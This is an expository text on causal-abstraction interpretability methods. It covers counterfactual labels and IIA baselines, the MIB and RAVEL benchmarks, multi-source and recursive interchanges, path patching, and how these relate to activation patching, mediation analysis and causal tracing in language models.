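The counterfactual label is the algorithm's output after a swap, and it serves as the correct answer for the network. In the earlier example with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the label for swapping the partial sum P is 12. Swapping W, which carries the third number, gives 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 for the same two inputs, so the label depends on the variable as well as the input pair. A short program can compute millions of labels before anyone runs the network.

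### From a hypothesis to a test set

An experimenter usually builds a test set as follows:

1. Choose the variable to test and the site that the alignment pairs with it.
2. Draw pairs of inputs, either at random or according to a plan.
3. Run the algorithm on each pair, make the swap, and record the label.
4. Discard pairs that contain an input the network gets wrong.
5. If the site has to be found by searching, set some pairs aside for the final test.

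Researchers often discard inputs that the network gets wrong, but this is optional. It makes failed swaps easier to interpret. Geiger and colleagues did it in 2021, as did Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) in *MIB*, a benchmark that supplies input pairs and labels for comparing interpretability methods.

Filtering also limits what the score covers. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, answered 65% of the benchmark's addition problems correctly, while Meta's Llama-3.1 8B answered 96%. If errors on the base and source are independent, the filter keeps about 42% of random pairs for Gemma and 92% for Llama, so the same IIA would describe most of Llama's behaviour on the task but less than half of Gemma's. The discarded inputs are unlikely to be a random sample. If a network mostly failed on sums that involve a carry, for example, the filter would remove many of the pairs needed to test a carry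 variable. A filtered test also can't show whether the algorithm explains the network's mistakes.

Pairs set aside for the final test should also be new in the respect being tested, because a new pair can still contain inputs, names or phrasings that the search has already used. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions about cities, verbs and other entities, therefore divides its data in two ways. One division reserves a quarter of the entities for the final test, and the other reserves a quarter of the question templates. What the paper's best method found in the early layers of Llama2-7B didn't work for cities outside the training set, a weakness that reusing the same cities could have hidden.

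### Pairs that distinguish rival hypotheses

Some pairs are much more informative than others. Suppose a site in the adding network carries a subset of the three digits, and the rest of the network adds the others. There are eight possible subsets, including the empty one. The table gives the expected output for each when the base is (1, 2, 3).

| Digits the site carries | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 9, 8) |
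|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 13 |
| z | 9 | 11 |
| x and y | 12 | 16 |
| x and z | 12 | 14 |
| y and z | 12 | 18 |
| All three | 15 | 21 |

Each digit of (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the corresponding digit of the base, so the output shows how many digits the site carries but not which ones. For example, an output of 12 is consistent with x + y, x + z and y + z. With (4, 9, 8), the digits increase by 3, 7 and 5, so all eight predictions are different.

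More generally, a pair separates all eight possibilities if the sizes of the three differences are nonzero and distinct, and none is the sum of the other two. About a third of the million ordered pairs (336,192) meet this condition, so a random sample of twenty will almost certainly include several, while a few neat examples chosen by hand might include none.

A pair that separates all eight possibilities can still miss a ninth. With the source (4, 9, 8), the earlier network whose site holds 2z outputs 16, which is also the prediction for x + y. The source (4, 5, 7) looks less informative, but it distinguished the two. Because nobody can list every rival hypothesis in advance, a test needs many varied pairs.

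The same reasoning applies to designing tests for language models. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues test an algorithm that first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up the label printed there. To separate its two variables, the position and the answer label, the benchmark includes sources that change the position, the labels or both.

Suppose the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second option is correct, so the answer is C. The table shows what different sites would produce.

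| Source question | If the site carries the position | If it carries the label | If it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same labels, fourth option correct | A | A | C |
| Labels K, B, Q, D, second option correct | C | B | C |
| Labels K, B, Q, D, fourth option correct | A | D | C |

Only the last kind of source, which changes both the position and the labels, distinguishes between a site that carries the position, one that carries the label, and one that has no effect. If only the position changes, the expected answer is the same whether the site carries the position or the label. If only the labels change, a site that carries the position gives the same answer as one that has no effect.

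Muratore and Mathis report separate scores for the three kinds of pair. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions of a hidden vector to swap, to find the position variable in Gemma-2 2B. The resulting site scored 100% when only the position changed, 89.5% when only the labels changed and 85.6% when both did. Testing only the first kind of pair would have given a perfect score.

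### What a site with no effect would score

A site that has no effect on the model's output still passes every swap that should leave the answer unchanged. Geiger and colleagues call a pair impactful if swapping the variable's value changes the algorithm's output. In 2021 they counted a set of inputs as evidence only if it contained at least one impactful pair.

In the AND task, a site with no effect scores 75% because only 4 of the 16 ordered pairs of base and source are impactful for the variable that records the first input. In eight of the pairs, the base's second input is False, so the answer stays False whatever happens to the first variable. In the other eight, the second input is True, so the answer changes only if the base and source have different first inputs, which happens in four pairs. The answer should stay the same in the remaining 12, and swapping a site with no effect always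 leaves it the same.

If q is the share of impactful pairs, then:

IIA = q × accuracy on impactful pairs + (1 − q) × accuracy on the other pairs

In a network that answers every ordinary input correctly, a site with no effect has an accuracy of 0 on impactful pairs and 1 on the others, so its IIA is 1 − q. For the partial sum in the adding network, this baseline is 6.7%, because two random inputs rarely have the same partial sum. A score of 75% would be strong evidence of some effect in the adding network but no evidence of one in the AND task.

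The next table compares four sites an experimenter might pair with the first input. The second row describes a site that carries the network's whole answer, so swapping it always produces the source's answer. The third row describes h1 from the AND network that Geiger and colleagues used in 2022. The last column gives impactful pairs and other pairs equal weight.

| Site | Correct on 4 impactful pairs | Correct on 12 other pairs | IIA | IIA with equal weight |
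|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 12 | 75% | 50% |
| Carries the whole answer | 3 | 9 | 75% | 75% |
| h1 in the example network | 2 | 11 | 81.25% | 70.8% |
| Carries exactly the first input | 4 | 12 | 100% | 100% |

The example network scores 81.25%, only 6.25 points above the score for doing nothing. It gets two of the four impactful pairs right. In both, the answer should change from True to False, and the network never changes an answer from False to True.

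Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the idle site's score to 50%, but not that of the site that carries the whole answer, which now beats h1. Testing only impactful pairs would also favour that site, since it gets three of the four right. The other pairs are needed to detect a site that carries too much. For example, copying the whole answer from (True, False) into a run on (True, True) changes the output from True to False, but it should stay True because the first input is the same in both.

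Balancing the pairs is therefore useful, but researchers also need to report what uninformative swaps score on the same test. Three such baselines are easy to run: no swap, a swap along random directions of the vector, and a swap of the whole vector. Asiaee recommends that every report describe its sampling. That description should include the share of impactful pairs, because readers can't work out the no-swap score without it.

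In *MIB*, the baselines vary widely between variables. For two-digit addition, the benchmark tests a variable that records whether the units digits produce a carry. Half of the sources are random, and they change the carry about half the time. The other half always require a different output. For example, the base might be 17 + 75, which has a carry, and the source 11 + 71, which doesn't. The two inputs have the same tens digits, but the swap should change the answer from 92 to 82. About a quarter of the pairs require no change, so swapping a site that has no effect on the output should score about 25%. When Muratore and Mathis swapped random directions, they got 26% in both models they tested.

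For the position variable in multiple-choice questions, making no swap scored 33.3% when the three kinds of pair had equal weight. This matches the earlier table, where making no swap gives the right answer only for pairs in which the labels change but the position doesn't.

Some tests contain no impactful pairs at all. One task in the benchmark has GPT-2 Small finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. One variable records which name is repeated. According to the benchmark's high-level model, changing this variable alone weakens the preference for the right name but doesn't reverse it. Making no swap therefore scores 100%, and IIA can't distinguish a good site from one that has no effect. The benchmark instead scores this task by how closely the network's preference matches a predicted number.

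### Testing that other answers stay the same

In *RAVEL*, Huang and colleagues tested the two demands on a site separately. Their data cover five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each, such as country, language and continent. They asked whether a method can find a part of a language model's hidden vector that carries one attribute without the others.

Suppose the attribute is the continent. The experimenter takes the proposed site's value from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" and copies it into runs on questions about Paris:

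- The Cause test asks for the continent of Paris. The answer should change from Europe to Asia.
- The Iso test, short for isolation, asks about something else, such as the language people speak in Paris. The answer should still be French.

The labels come from a table of facts. If the question is about the target attribute, the label is the source city's value. Otherwise, it is the base city's value. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two tests, and the Iso test weights every non-target attribute equally.

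Swapping more of the vector generally raised the score on the Cause test and lowered the score on the Iso test. In one case, swapping the directions found for the continent also changed the time zone in 62% of swaps, which a test of the continent alone would not have detected.

In Llama2-7B, replacing the whole vector at the last token of the name of the entity in the prompt, such as a city, scored 40.5% on new entities and 39.5% on new templates. Ordinary DAS, which learns only from the Cause test, scored 56.5% and 57.3%. A version that learns from both tests scored highest, at 60.1% and 65.6%.

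If the model answers every question correctly without a swap, a site where swapping has no effect on the output passes the whole Iso test and scores at least 50% overall. Huang and colleagues generally kept only questions that the model answers correctly, so doing nothing would probably score higher than the whole-vector baseline of about 40%. Sparse autoencoder features scored 48.6% and 46.8%, which is better than replacing the whole vector but probably worse than leaving it unchanged. The researchers also chose the best of the model's layers by its score on the test data, so the reported figures are somewhat optimistic.

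Some failures may be due more to the model than to the method. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. A perfect score on both tests may be impossible if the model doesn't store the two attributes separately. By contrast, the best method could separate language from continent.

*MIB* includes a smaller version of this test with three attributes: country, continent and language. Half of the base questions ask about the attribute that the swap targets, and half ask about another. Half of the sources are questions about a different attribute, and the rest are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. A site where the swap has no effect should therefore score at least 50%. In Gemma-2 2B, random directions averaged 50% for country, 55% for language and 61% for continent across the layers. The differences probably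 arise because two cities share a continent more often than a language or a country, and when they share the target attribute, the swap should not change the answer. DAS averaged 57%, 62% and 75%, so its score for country was only 7 points above that of random directions.

### Declaring the expected answers

Running an algorithm to get labels works well for addition, but no short program can answer school science questions. *MIB* includes such questions from the ARC dataset. The high-level model for this task looks up the position of the correct option, so the labels depend on an answer key.

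Muratore and Mathis developed Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI) to avoid the need for either an algorithm or a key. The experimenter supplies a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for how the answer should change after a swap. When the variable is the position in a multiple-choice question, the list contains the labels in the order they appear.

For position, the base question should take on the source's position. If the network gives 82% of its probability to the second option and 6% to each of the other three when run on the source, it should give the same percentages to the base's options in the same order after the swap, whatever their labels are. PSI then learns a small set of directions in the hidden vector for which swaps produce this result. For city attributes, the answer should change to the source's value only if the base question asks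 about the target attribute. Otherwise it should stay the same.

The experimenter still has to propose a variable and predict its effects, but doesn't have to describe how the network computes it. How much work this saves depends on the task. For the carry in 47 + 28, the experimenter has to work out the sum to list the two possible answers, 75 with the carry and 65 without it.

On multiple-choice questions, science questions and addition, PSI's best layer equalled or beat the published DAS score in 10 of 12 comparisons and was about a point lower in the other two, but PSI was trained on more data and for more steps than DAS. With equal training on one site in Gemma-2 2B, DAS scored 91.7%, and three versions of PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%. On the city questions, PSI did worse than DAS in all six comparisons. The network's own probabilities were a poor source of labels for these questions.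 For continent, the network's most probable answer was correct on only 43.8% of prompts.

Muratore and Mathis also measured how much careful pairing of inputs matters during training. They kept the benchmark's base and source questions but shuffled which source went with which base. Accuracy fell by 0.07 points when the labels came from the network's own answers and by 1.34 points when they came from the benchmark. Drawing the sources from the smaller set of base questions lowered accuracy by another 5.63 points. For training, a varied supply of sources therefore mattered more than careful matching. All of these scores come from the benchmark's designed test pairs, so they don't show that random pairs are good enough for testing.

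Using the network's own answers as labels also lets researchers study its mistakes. On the science questions, Muratore and Mathis trained on all 2,241 examples, including the roughly one fifth that Gemma-2 2B gets wrong. They then tested 111 pairs in which the network had answered the source question incorrectly. After a swap along PSI's directions, the network chose the position of its own wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the answer key. Excluding the network's mistakes, as the benchmark's test does, reversed the order, with 71.5% for the directions trained on the key and 70.0% for PSI's.

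The same researchers trained a version that can set a variable without any source input. It produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time for multiple-choice position and 63.7% of the time for the carry. Swapping in the carry from a real source input produced the expected answer 50.8% of the time, which is about chance.

Finally, Muratore and Mathis changed the option labels in the multiple-choice questions from the original capital letters, without retraining. When both questions used lowercase letters, swaps along the directions learned by PSI and by DAS transferred the position in every test pair. When the source used digits and the base used capitals, they did so in 92% to 96% of pairs. But when the base used digits and the source used capitals, they succeeded in only 45% to 49% of pairs, compared with 32% when no swap was made. The network could still do the task with digit labels,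 answering 95% of those questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis conclude that with digit labels, the network doesn't rely on these directions alone to answer.

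## Swaps from several sources and swaps within swaps

Each swap so far has changed only one variable. An algorithm with two intermediate variables also predicts what happens when both change at once, and a network can match every separate prediction but fail the combined one. Testing the combined prediction requires a multi-source interchange, in which different sites receive values from different source inputs during the same run.

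### Changing two variables at once

Geiger and colleagues gave the general definition in 2025. The experimenter chooses k source inputs and k sites, one site for each source. The sites can't overlap, because a neuron can hold only one value at a time. The experimenter runs the model on each source, records the values at the matching site, and then runs the model on the base with every site held at its recorded values. In the notation used earlier, the altered model is:

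M with V1 ← GetVals(M, s1, V1), …, Vk ← GetVals(M, sk, Vk)

With one source, this is the ordinary interchange intervention.

Hierarchical equality, the shape-matching task from the first section, is a convenient test case because its algorithm has two intermediate variables. Y1 records whether the first two shapes match, Y2 records whether the last two match, and the output is True if Y1 and Y2 are equal.

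In the base (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. The table shows what the algorithm predicts after each swap.

| Swap | Y1 | Y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | False | False |
| Y1 from (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) | False | False | True |
| Y2 from (triangle, triangle, square, square) | True | True | True |
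| Both | False | True | False |

Each swap alone changes the answer, and the two together change it back. A network whose sites had no effect would therefore pass this double swap but fail both single ones. Sites with no effect often pass by chance in this task. With three shapes, a random pair matches a third of the time, so a random source changes a given variable in 4/9 of cases. A double swap changes the answer only when exactly one of the two variables changes, which happens in 40/81 of cases. If the network answers every ordinary input correctly, sites with no effect would score 55.6% on single swaps and 50.6% on double swaps.

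### How quickly the number of swaps grows

Three possible shapes in four positions give 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 single-source swaps for each variable and 81³ = 531,441 double-source swaps. In general, n inputs and k sources give n^(k+1) swaps, because the experimenter chooses a base as well as the sources. Adding a fourth shape would raise the number of inputs to 256 and the number of double-source swaps to 16.8 million. The network that adds three digits has 1,000 inputs and therefore a billion double-source swaps.

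Geiger and colleagues used a program to verify that the algorithm is an abstraction of their handmade shape-matching network. Lorenz and Tull's definition of interchange abstraction requires agreement for every collection of non-overlapping sets of variables, each set with its own source. Nobody could run all of these swaps for an algorithm with many variables. With 81 inputs and ten intermediate variables, there would be about 10²¹ swaps with ten sources, not counting those with fewer.

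As with single swaps, a random sample of about 4,600 double swaps gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points. But such a sample provides little evidence about single swaps, because only about one in 40 double swaps in the shape task uses the base itself as a source, which in effect makes it a single swap. If a report mixes the two kinds, its IIA depends on the proportion of each, so separate scores are more informative.

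### What the double swap adds

Suppose site A is paired with Y1 and site B with Y2, and neither site affects the other, as when both are in the same layer. Let R be everything else in the network's state at that point that can affect the output without passing through A or B. The network's output is then a function f of A, B and R.

Compare two swaps. The first is a double swap on base b, with A from s1 and B from s2. The second is a single swap that uses s2 as the base and takes only A from s1:

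- Double swap: f(A from s1, B from s2, R from b)
- Single swap: f(A from s1, B from s2, R from s2)

The algorithm predicts the same output for both swaps, because it compares Y1 from s1 with Y2 from s2 in each case. In the network, the two swaps differ only in R. If the output depends only on A and B, R makes no difference, and each of the 531,441 double swaps repeats the result of a single swap.

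The handmade network is such a case, because its two sites together make up the whole first hidden layer and no information can bypass them. The test is even easier here because the first site depends only on the first pair of shapes and the second site only on the second pair. For example, taking Y1 from a run on (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) and putting it into a run on (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) gives exactly the same result as an ordinary run on (square, triangle, triangle, square). Every swap is equivalent to some ordinary run, so a network built this way passes all the swaps if it answers the 81 inputs correctly. Training doesn't usually separate the inputs this cleanly, and even the small mixing of inputs in the AND network made some swaps fail.

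If copies of the information bypass the two sites, the double swap can give a different result. For example, a network might store Y1 at A and Y2 at B and keep a second copy of each elsewhere in the layer. Its output layer compares A with B, as the algorithm does, but reverses the answer if both A and B differ from their copies.

On an ordinary input, both sites match their copies and the network's output is correct. A single swap can make only one site differ from its copy, so the reversal never happens and the network passes all 13,122 single swaps. But the double swap in the worked example changes Y1 from True to False and Y2 from False to True. Both sites then differ from their copies, so the network outputs True instead of False. The reversal happens whenever a double swap changes both variables, which is in (4/9)² = 16/81 of cases, so the network scores 80.2% on double swaps.

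If neither site feeds into the other, a network that passes all the double swaps must also pass all the single ones. A double swap whose second source is the base gives B the value it would have had anyway, so it is the same as a single swap of A. The full set of double swaps therefore includes all the single swaps.

### Double swaps in a trained language model

A swap in a language model usually changes part of the vector at one token and leaves the other tokens' vectors unchanged, so information can bypass the swapped site by many routes. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another and included double swaps when they tested it.

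The two sentences in each example differ by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail "The people are not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second. It outputs the relation between the words, reversed if there is a negation. BERT answered every training and test example correctly.

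The researchers looked for both variables in the vector of the extra token that BERT uses for classification. They used distributed interchanges, which swap values along directions of a vector instead of swapping whole neurons, and learned the directions with DAS. For the two-variable algorithm, they randomly chose between swapping one variable from one source and swapping both from two sources. The table shows IIA for this algorithm and for a simpler one that has a variable only for the relation between the words.

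| Directions per variable | Algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Both variables | 65% | 96% | 91% |
| 64 | Word relation only | 88% | 100% | 97% |
| 128 | Both variables | 65% | 99% | 92% |
| 128 | Word relation only | 88% | 100% | 99% |
| 256 | Both variables | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| 256 | Word relation only | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The two-variable algorithm scored 100% at layer 9 with 256 directions for each variable. This average includes the double swaps, so almost all of them must have succeeded. A double swap at this size replaces 512 of the vector's 768 directions. The other 256, and the vectors of all the other tokens, still come from the base and could have carried the base's negation or word relation to the output. The score suggests that any such copies had almost no influence on the answer. An alignment that used whole neurons, chosen to be as close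 as possible to the learned directions, scored only 51%.

The lower scores are harder to interpret. At layer 11, the two-variable algorithm scored 86% with 256 directions, while the simpler one scored 100%. Failures of the double swaps or of the single swaps for negation could explain the gap, and the paper doesn't separate the two. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they are the best of three runs and come from the 24,000 swaps used to learn the directions.

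Geiger and colleagues searched within the directions for the word relation at layer 9 and found a smaller set that carried the identity of a word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. They concluded that what looked like a record of the relation was really a record of the two words, so the perfect score also does not show that BERT stores the relation as a single item.

### Taking a value from a run that was itself changed

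A multi-source interchange takes every replacement value from an ordinary run. This is a limitation when one site feeds another. Consider an algorithm that adds four numbers in sequence:

- P = first + second
- Q = P + third
- O = Q + fourth

On the base (1, 2, 3, 4), P is 3, Q is 6 and the output is 10. Suppose the experimenter takes P from (4, 5, 6, 7), where it is 9, and Q from (0, 1, 7, 2), where it is 8. The output is then 8 + 4 = 12. The new value of P has no effect, because Q is held at 8 and P can influence the output only through Q.

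A recursive interchange lets the first swap affect the second. For example, the experimenter takes P = 9 from the run on (4, 5, 6, 7) and inserts it into a run on (0, 1, 7, 2), where Q becomes 9 + 7 = 16. Copying this Q into the base run gives 16 + 4 = 20. Geiger and colleagues define such swaps by depth. An ordinary interchange has depth 0, and one of depth m + 1 takes its values from runs altered by interchanges of depth m, so the example has depth 1.

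Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) illustrate both kinds of swap on GPT-2 with *pyvene*, a software library for interventions on neural networks. The base is "The capital of Spain is", and the sources are "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is".

For the multi-source version, they copied the layer 3 vectors for "language" and "Italy" into the base run at the same time. For the recursive version, they first copied the "language" vector into the run on "The capital of Italy is". They then copied the layer 10 vector for the last word, "is", from that altered run into the base run. In both cases, "Italian" was among the model's five most probable next words.

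These are single demonstrations with no accuracy score, and the second is less surprising than the first. Layer 10 is the second-to-last layer in this version of GPT-2, and the model predicts the next word from the last word's vector. The swap may therefore have copied an almost finished answer into the base run.

### Path patching

The most common use of recursive interchanges is path patching, which tests a connection between two parts of a network. An ordinary swap at one component shows the combined effect of every route from that component to the output, while path patching isolates one route. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find out which parts of GPT-2 Small directly influence one another.

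The experimenter chooses a sender, where the route begins, and a receiver, where it ends. Other components are frozen, meaning that they keep their values from the base run while the experimenter works out how the sender affects the receiver. A toy network with four components shows why freezing matters:

- H = the input
- F = 2 × H
- R = H + F
- O = R + F

The sender is H, the receiver is R, and F is frozen. The base input is 1 and the source input is 4. Path patching then takes four runs:

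1. Run the network on the source and record the sender. H is 4.
2. Run it on the base and record the components to be frozen. F is 2.
3. Run it on the base again with H set to 4 and F held at 2, and record the receiver. R is 4 + 2 = 6.
4. Run it on the base once more with only R set to 6. H and F take their ordinary values, so the output is 6 + 2 = 8.

The third run is a multi-source interchange in which the sender's value comes from the source and the frozen value from the base. Using the base as a source does make a difference here, because F would otherwise change with H. The fourth run makes the whole procedure a recursive interchange, because its value for R comes from an already altered run.

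The table compares this result with what happens when the experimenter blocks fewer routes.

| Intervention | R | Output | Change from the base run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Path patch from H to R with F frozen | 6 | 8 | +3 |
| Path patch from H to R with nothing frozen | 12 | 14 | +9 |
| Ordinary swap of H | 12 | 20 | +15 |

The direct route from H to R accounts for 3 of the 15 points. The route from H through F to R adds 6, and the route from H through F directly to the output adds 6. The three effects sum to 15 because every step in this network is linear. In a real network, the effect of one route can depend on the values passed along the others.

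Wang and colleagues applied the method to the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They used the name-completion task described earlier, in which a sentence mentions two people, one of them twice, and the model has to end it with the name that appeared only once. The source was the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no single right answer. When measuring one head's influence on a receiver, they froze all the other heads but recalculated the MLPs, so a "direct" route in their study can pass through MLPs but not through another head.

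They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other one. It averaged 3.56 without any intervention. When they patched the direct route from each head to the output, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of these heads increased the logit difference, and two reduced it. The researchers then made the three heads that increased it the receivers, and found four earlier heads that influenced where those three attended. By repeating this backward search and running other tests, they identified a circuit of 26 heads.

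*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the method to any number of paths and, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, treats the network as an arbitrary graph of computations. An experimenter can therefore test a claim about a whole set of paths at once.

Freezing can also reveal contributions that an ordinary intervention would hide. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the three supporting heads with averages and let the rest of the network respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Path patching, which froze the other heads so that they couldn't compensate, had shown that the same three heads had a large direct effect on the output.

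## How the method differs from activation patching and causal tracing

In their study of name completion, Wang and colleagues swapped activations to find out which attention heads affect the model's answer. Researchers usually call this activation patching. They copy activations from one run into another, most often to measure how much those activations affect the output. An interchange test can use the same swap, but researchers start from an algorithm and check whether the output becomes the specific answer that the algorithm predicts.

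### One operation, several names

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues proposed using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, because what people call an activation patch is typically an interchange intervention. Usage still varies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats activation patching, causal tracing and interchange interventions as one technique. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) separates them by purpose, since patching and tracing don't necessarily assume a complete high-level model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses "activation patching" more broadly to include ablation, which replaces activations with zeros, averages or random values.

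The broad usage can mislead, because deleting a value and swapping it measure different things. Suppose a component adds 5 to an answer's score on both the base and the source. Swapping its value changes nothing, while setting it to zero lowers the score by 5. If another component adds 0 on the base and 5 on the source, zeroing it changes nothing, while swapping it raises the score by 5. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for deletions made in a network's weights, showing that neither effect bounds the other without further assumptions.

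Zeros and averages also have no obvious counterpart in an algorithm. The source input determines what a swapped value represents, but a vector of zeros usually represents no particular partial sum, so the algorithm can't be used to predict its effect. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

Even the names of the two inputs vary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the base the "destination". Asiaee calls the base the "source" and the other input the "donor", whereas Geiger and colleagues use "source" for the other input. Many researchers call the inputs "clean" and "corrupted", which doesn't show which input the values come from.

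Asiaee divides the field by type of claim, which is more useful than dividing it by the names of the methods. Some researchers claim that a simpler model preserves a network's causal behaviour, and IIA measures how far that is true. Others claim that a component supports some behaviour, and activation patching and causal tracing measure how much.

### Causal mediation analysis

Patching takes its measure of importance from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect according to the route it takes. Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference, illustrated it with a drug that acts on a disease but also gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Aspirin is the mediator, and there are three effects to measure:

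- The total effect is the whole difference the drug makes.
- The direct effect is the difference the drug would make if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have without it.
- The indirect effect is the difference that the extra aspirin would make without the drug.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this to gender bias in GPT-2, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. Their measure, y, was the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". In their worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gave 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", so y was about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" gave 31.5% and 2.4%, so y rose to about 13.1. For a neuron z, the effects of this change are:

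- total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1
- direct effect = y(man, with z from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1
- indirect effect = y(nurse, with z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The indirect effect requires an interchange intervention with the nurse sentence as the base and the man sentence as the source, and the direct effect requires one with the roles reversed. With a network, an experimenter can compute every term for a single sentence, whereas medical researchers have to estimate such effects from groups of people because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

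To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" in sentences. Intervening on just 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small had as much effect as intervening on all of them. This shows which heads carry most of the effect that passes through attention, but not what those heads represent. They might represent the pronoun's gender, a stereotype about an occupation or something else that changes with the pronoun.

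Mediation analysis fits within causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues describe it as a test of a very small high-level model, a chain in which the input affects the mediator and the mediator affects the output. If the whole effect of changing the base input to the source input passes through a site, replacing that site's value with its value from the source input makes the network give the source's output. But the chain assigns no meaning to the mediator, so it rules out far less than an algorithm with named variables does.

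### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find out where a language model retrieves facts. The method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter records every hidden vector. The right answer is Seattle.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which are the vectors that represent those words before the first layer. The model then usually gets the answer wrong.
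3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the noise again but resets one vector, at one token and layer, to its value from the clean run. Everything after it computes as usual.

If P is the probability of the right answer, then:

- total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
- indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, could complete correctly. For each prompt, they drew ten samples of noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed.

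They also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last token of the name, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond what they measured. Restoring these outputs brings back the answer, but the experiment doesn't compare rival accounts of what the MLPs compute.

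### Noise and real inputs

Like an interchange test, causal tracing inserts a value from a real input, but it does so in a run where noise has corrupted the landmark's name. The noise turns the name into vectors that no word produces, so an algorithm has no landmark to look up and the experimenter has no particular wrong answer to expect. If the experimenter instead uses a real input such as "The Colosseum is in", the model has a definite alternative answer, Rome.

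A real input also lets the experimenter choose which property to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda give three examples for the Colosseum prompt. Swapping in values from "The Louvre is in" traces where the model handles the landmark, and swapping in values from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces where it handles the language of the prompt. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" traces where it handles which fact to recall. Random noise on the name can't separate these properties in the same way, because it may disturb everything the model derives from the name.

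Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two approaches directly. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and corrupted the subject either with noise or by replacing it with the other name. They restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the name. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found. Across different numbers of restored layers, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the peak with replaced names.

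Their second experiment used 500 name-completion prompts in GPT-2 Small. They corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, either with noise or by replacing it, and then restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The important heads differed between noise and replacement. With noise, a head in the first layer also appeared harmful on two of the three measures they tried, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps the model notice the repetition.

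Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts mechanisms it wasn't meant to affect. Their evidence comes from the three attention heads that directly support the right name. On ordinary prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on that name. Replacing one name with another preserves this pattern but swaps the two names' roles. With noise, the heads split their attention between the right name (26%) and the other one (21%). Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovers the full logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

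Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement produced the sharper peak. Meng and colleagues had found similar patterns with other noise distributions, but they were comparing kinds of noise, so those checks couldn't reveal a difference between noise and real inputs. Zhang and Nanda recommend using real replacements where possible, and noise when no similar word has the same number of tokens.

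They also examined restoring several layers at once. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. Such a peak therefore reflects the combined effect of the layers in the window, and each layer may have little effect on its own.

Real replacements also have a weakness, because the result depends on which word changes. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the three supporting heads. When they instead corrupted the first mention of that name and the other name, almost every variant of the method found all three. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task.

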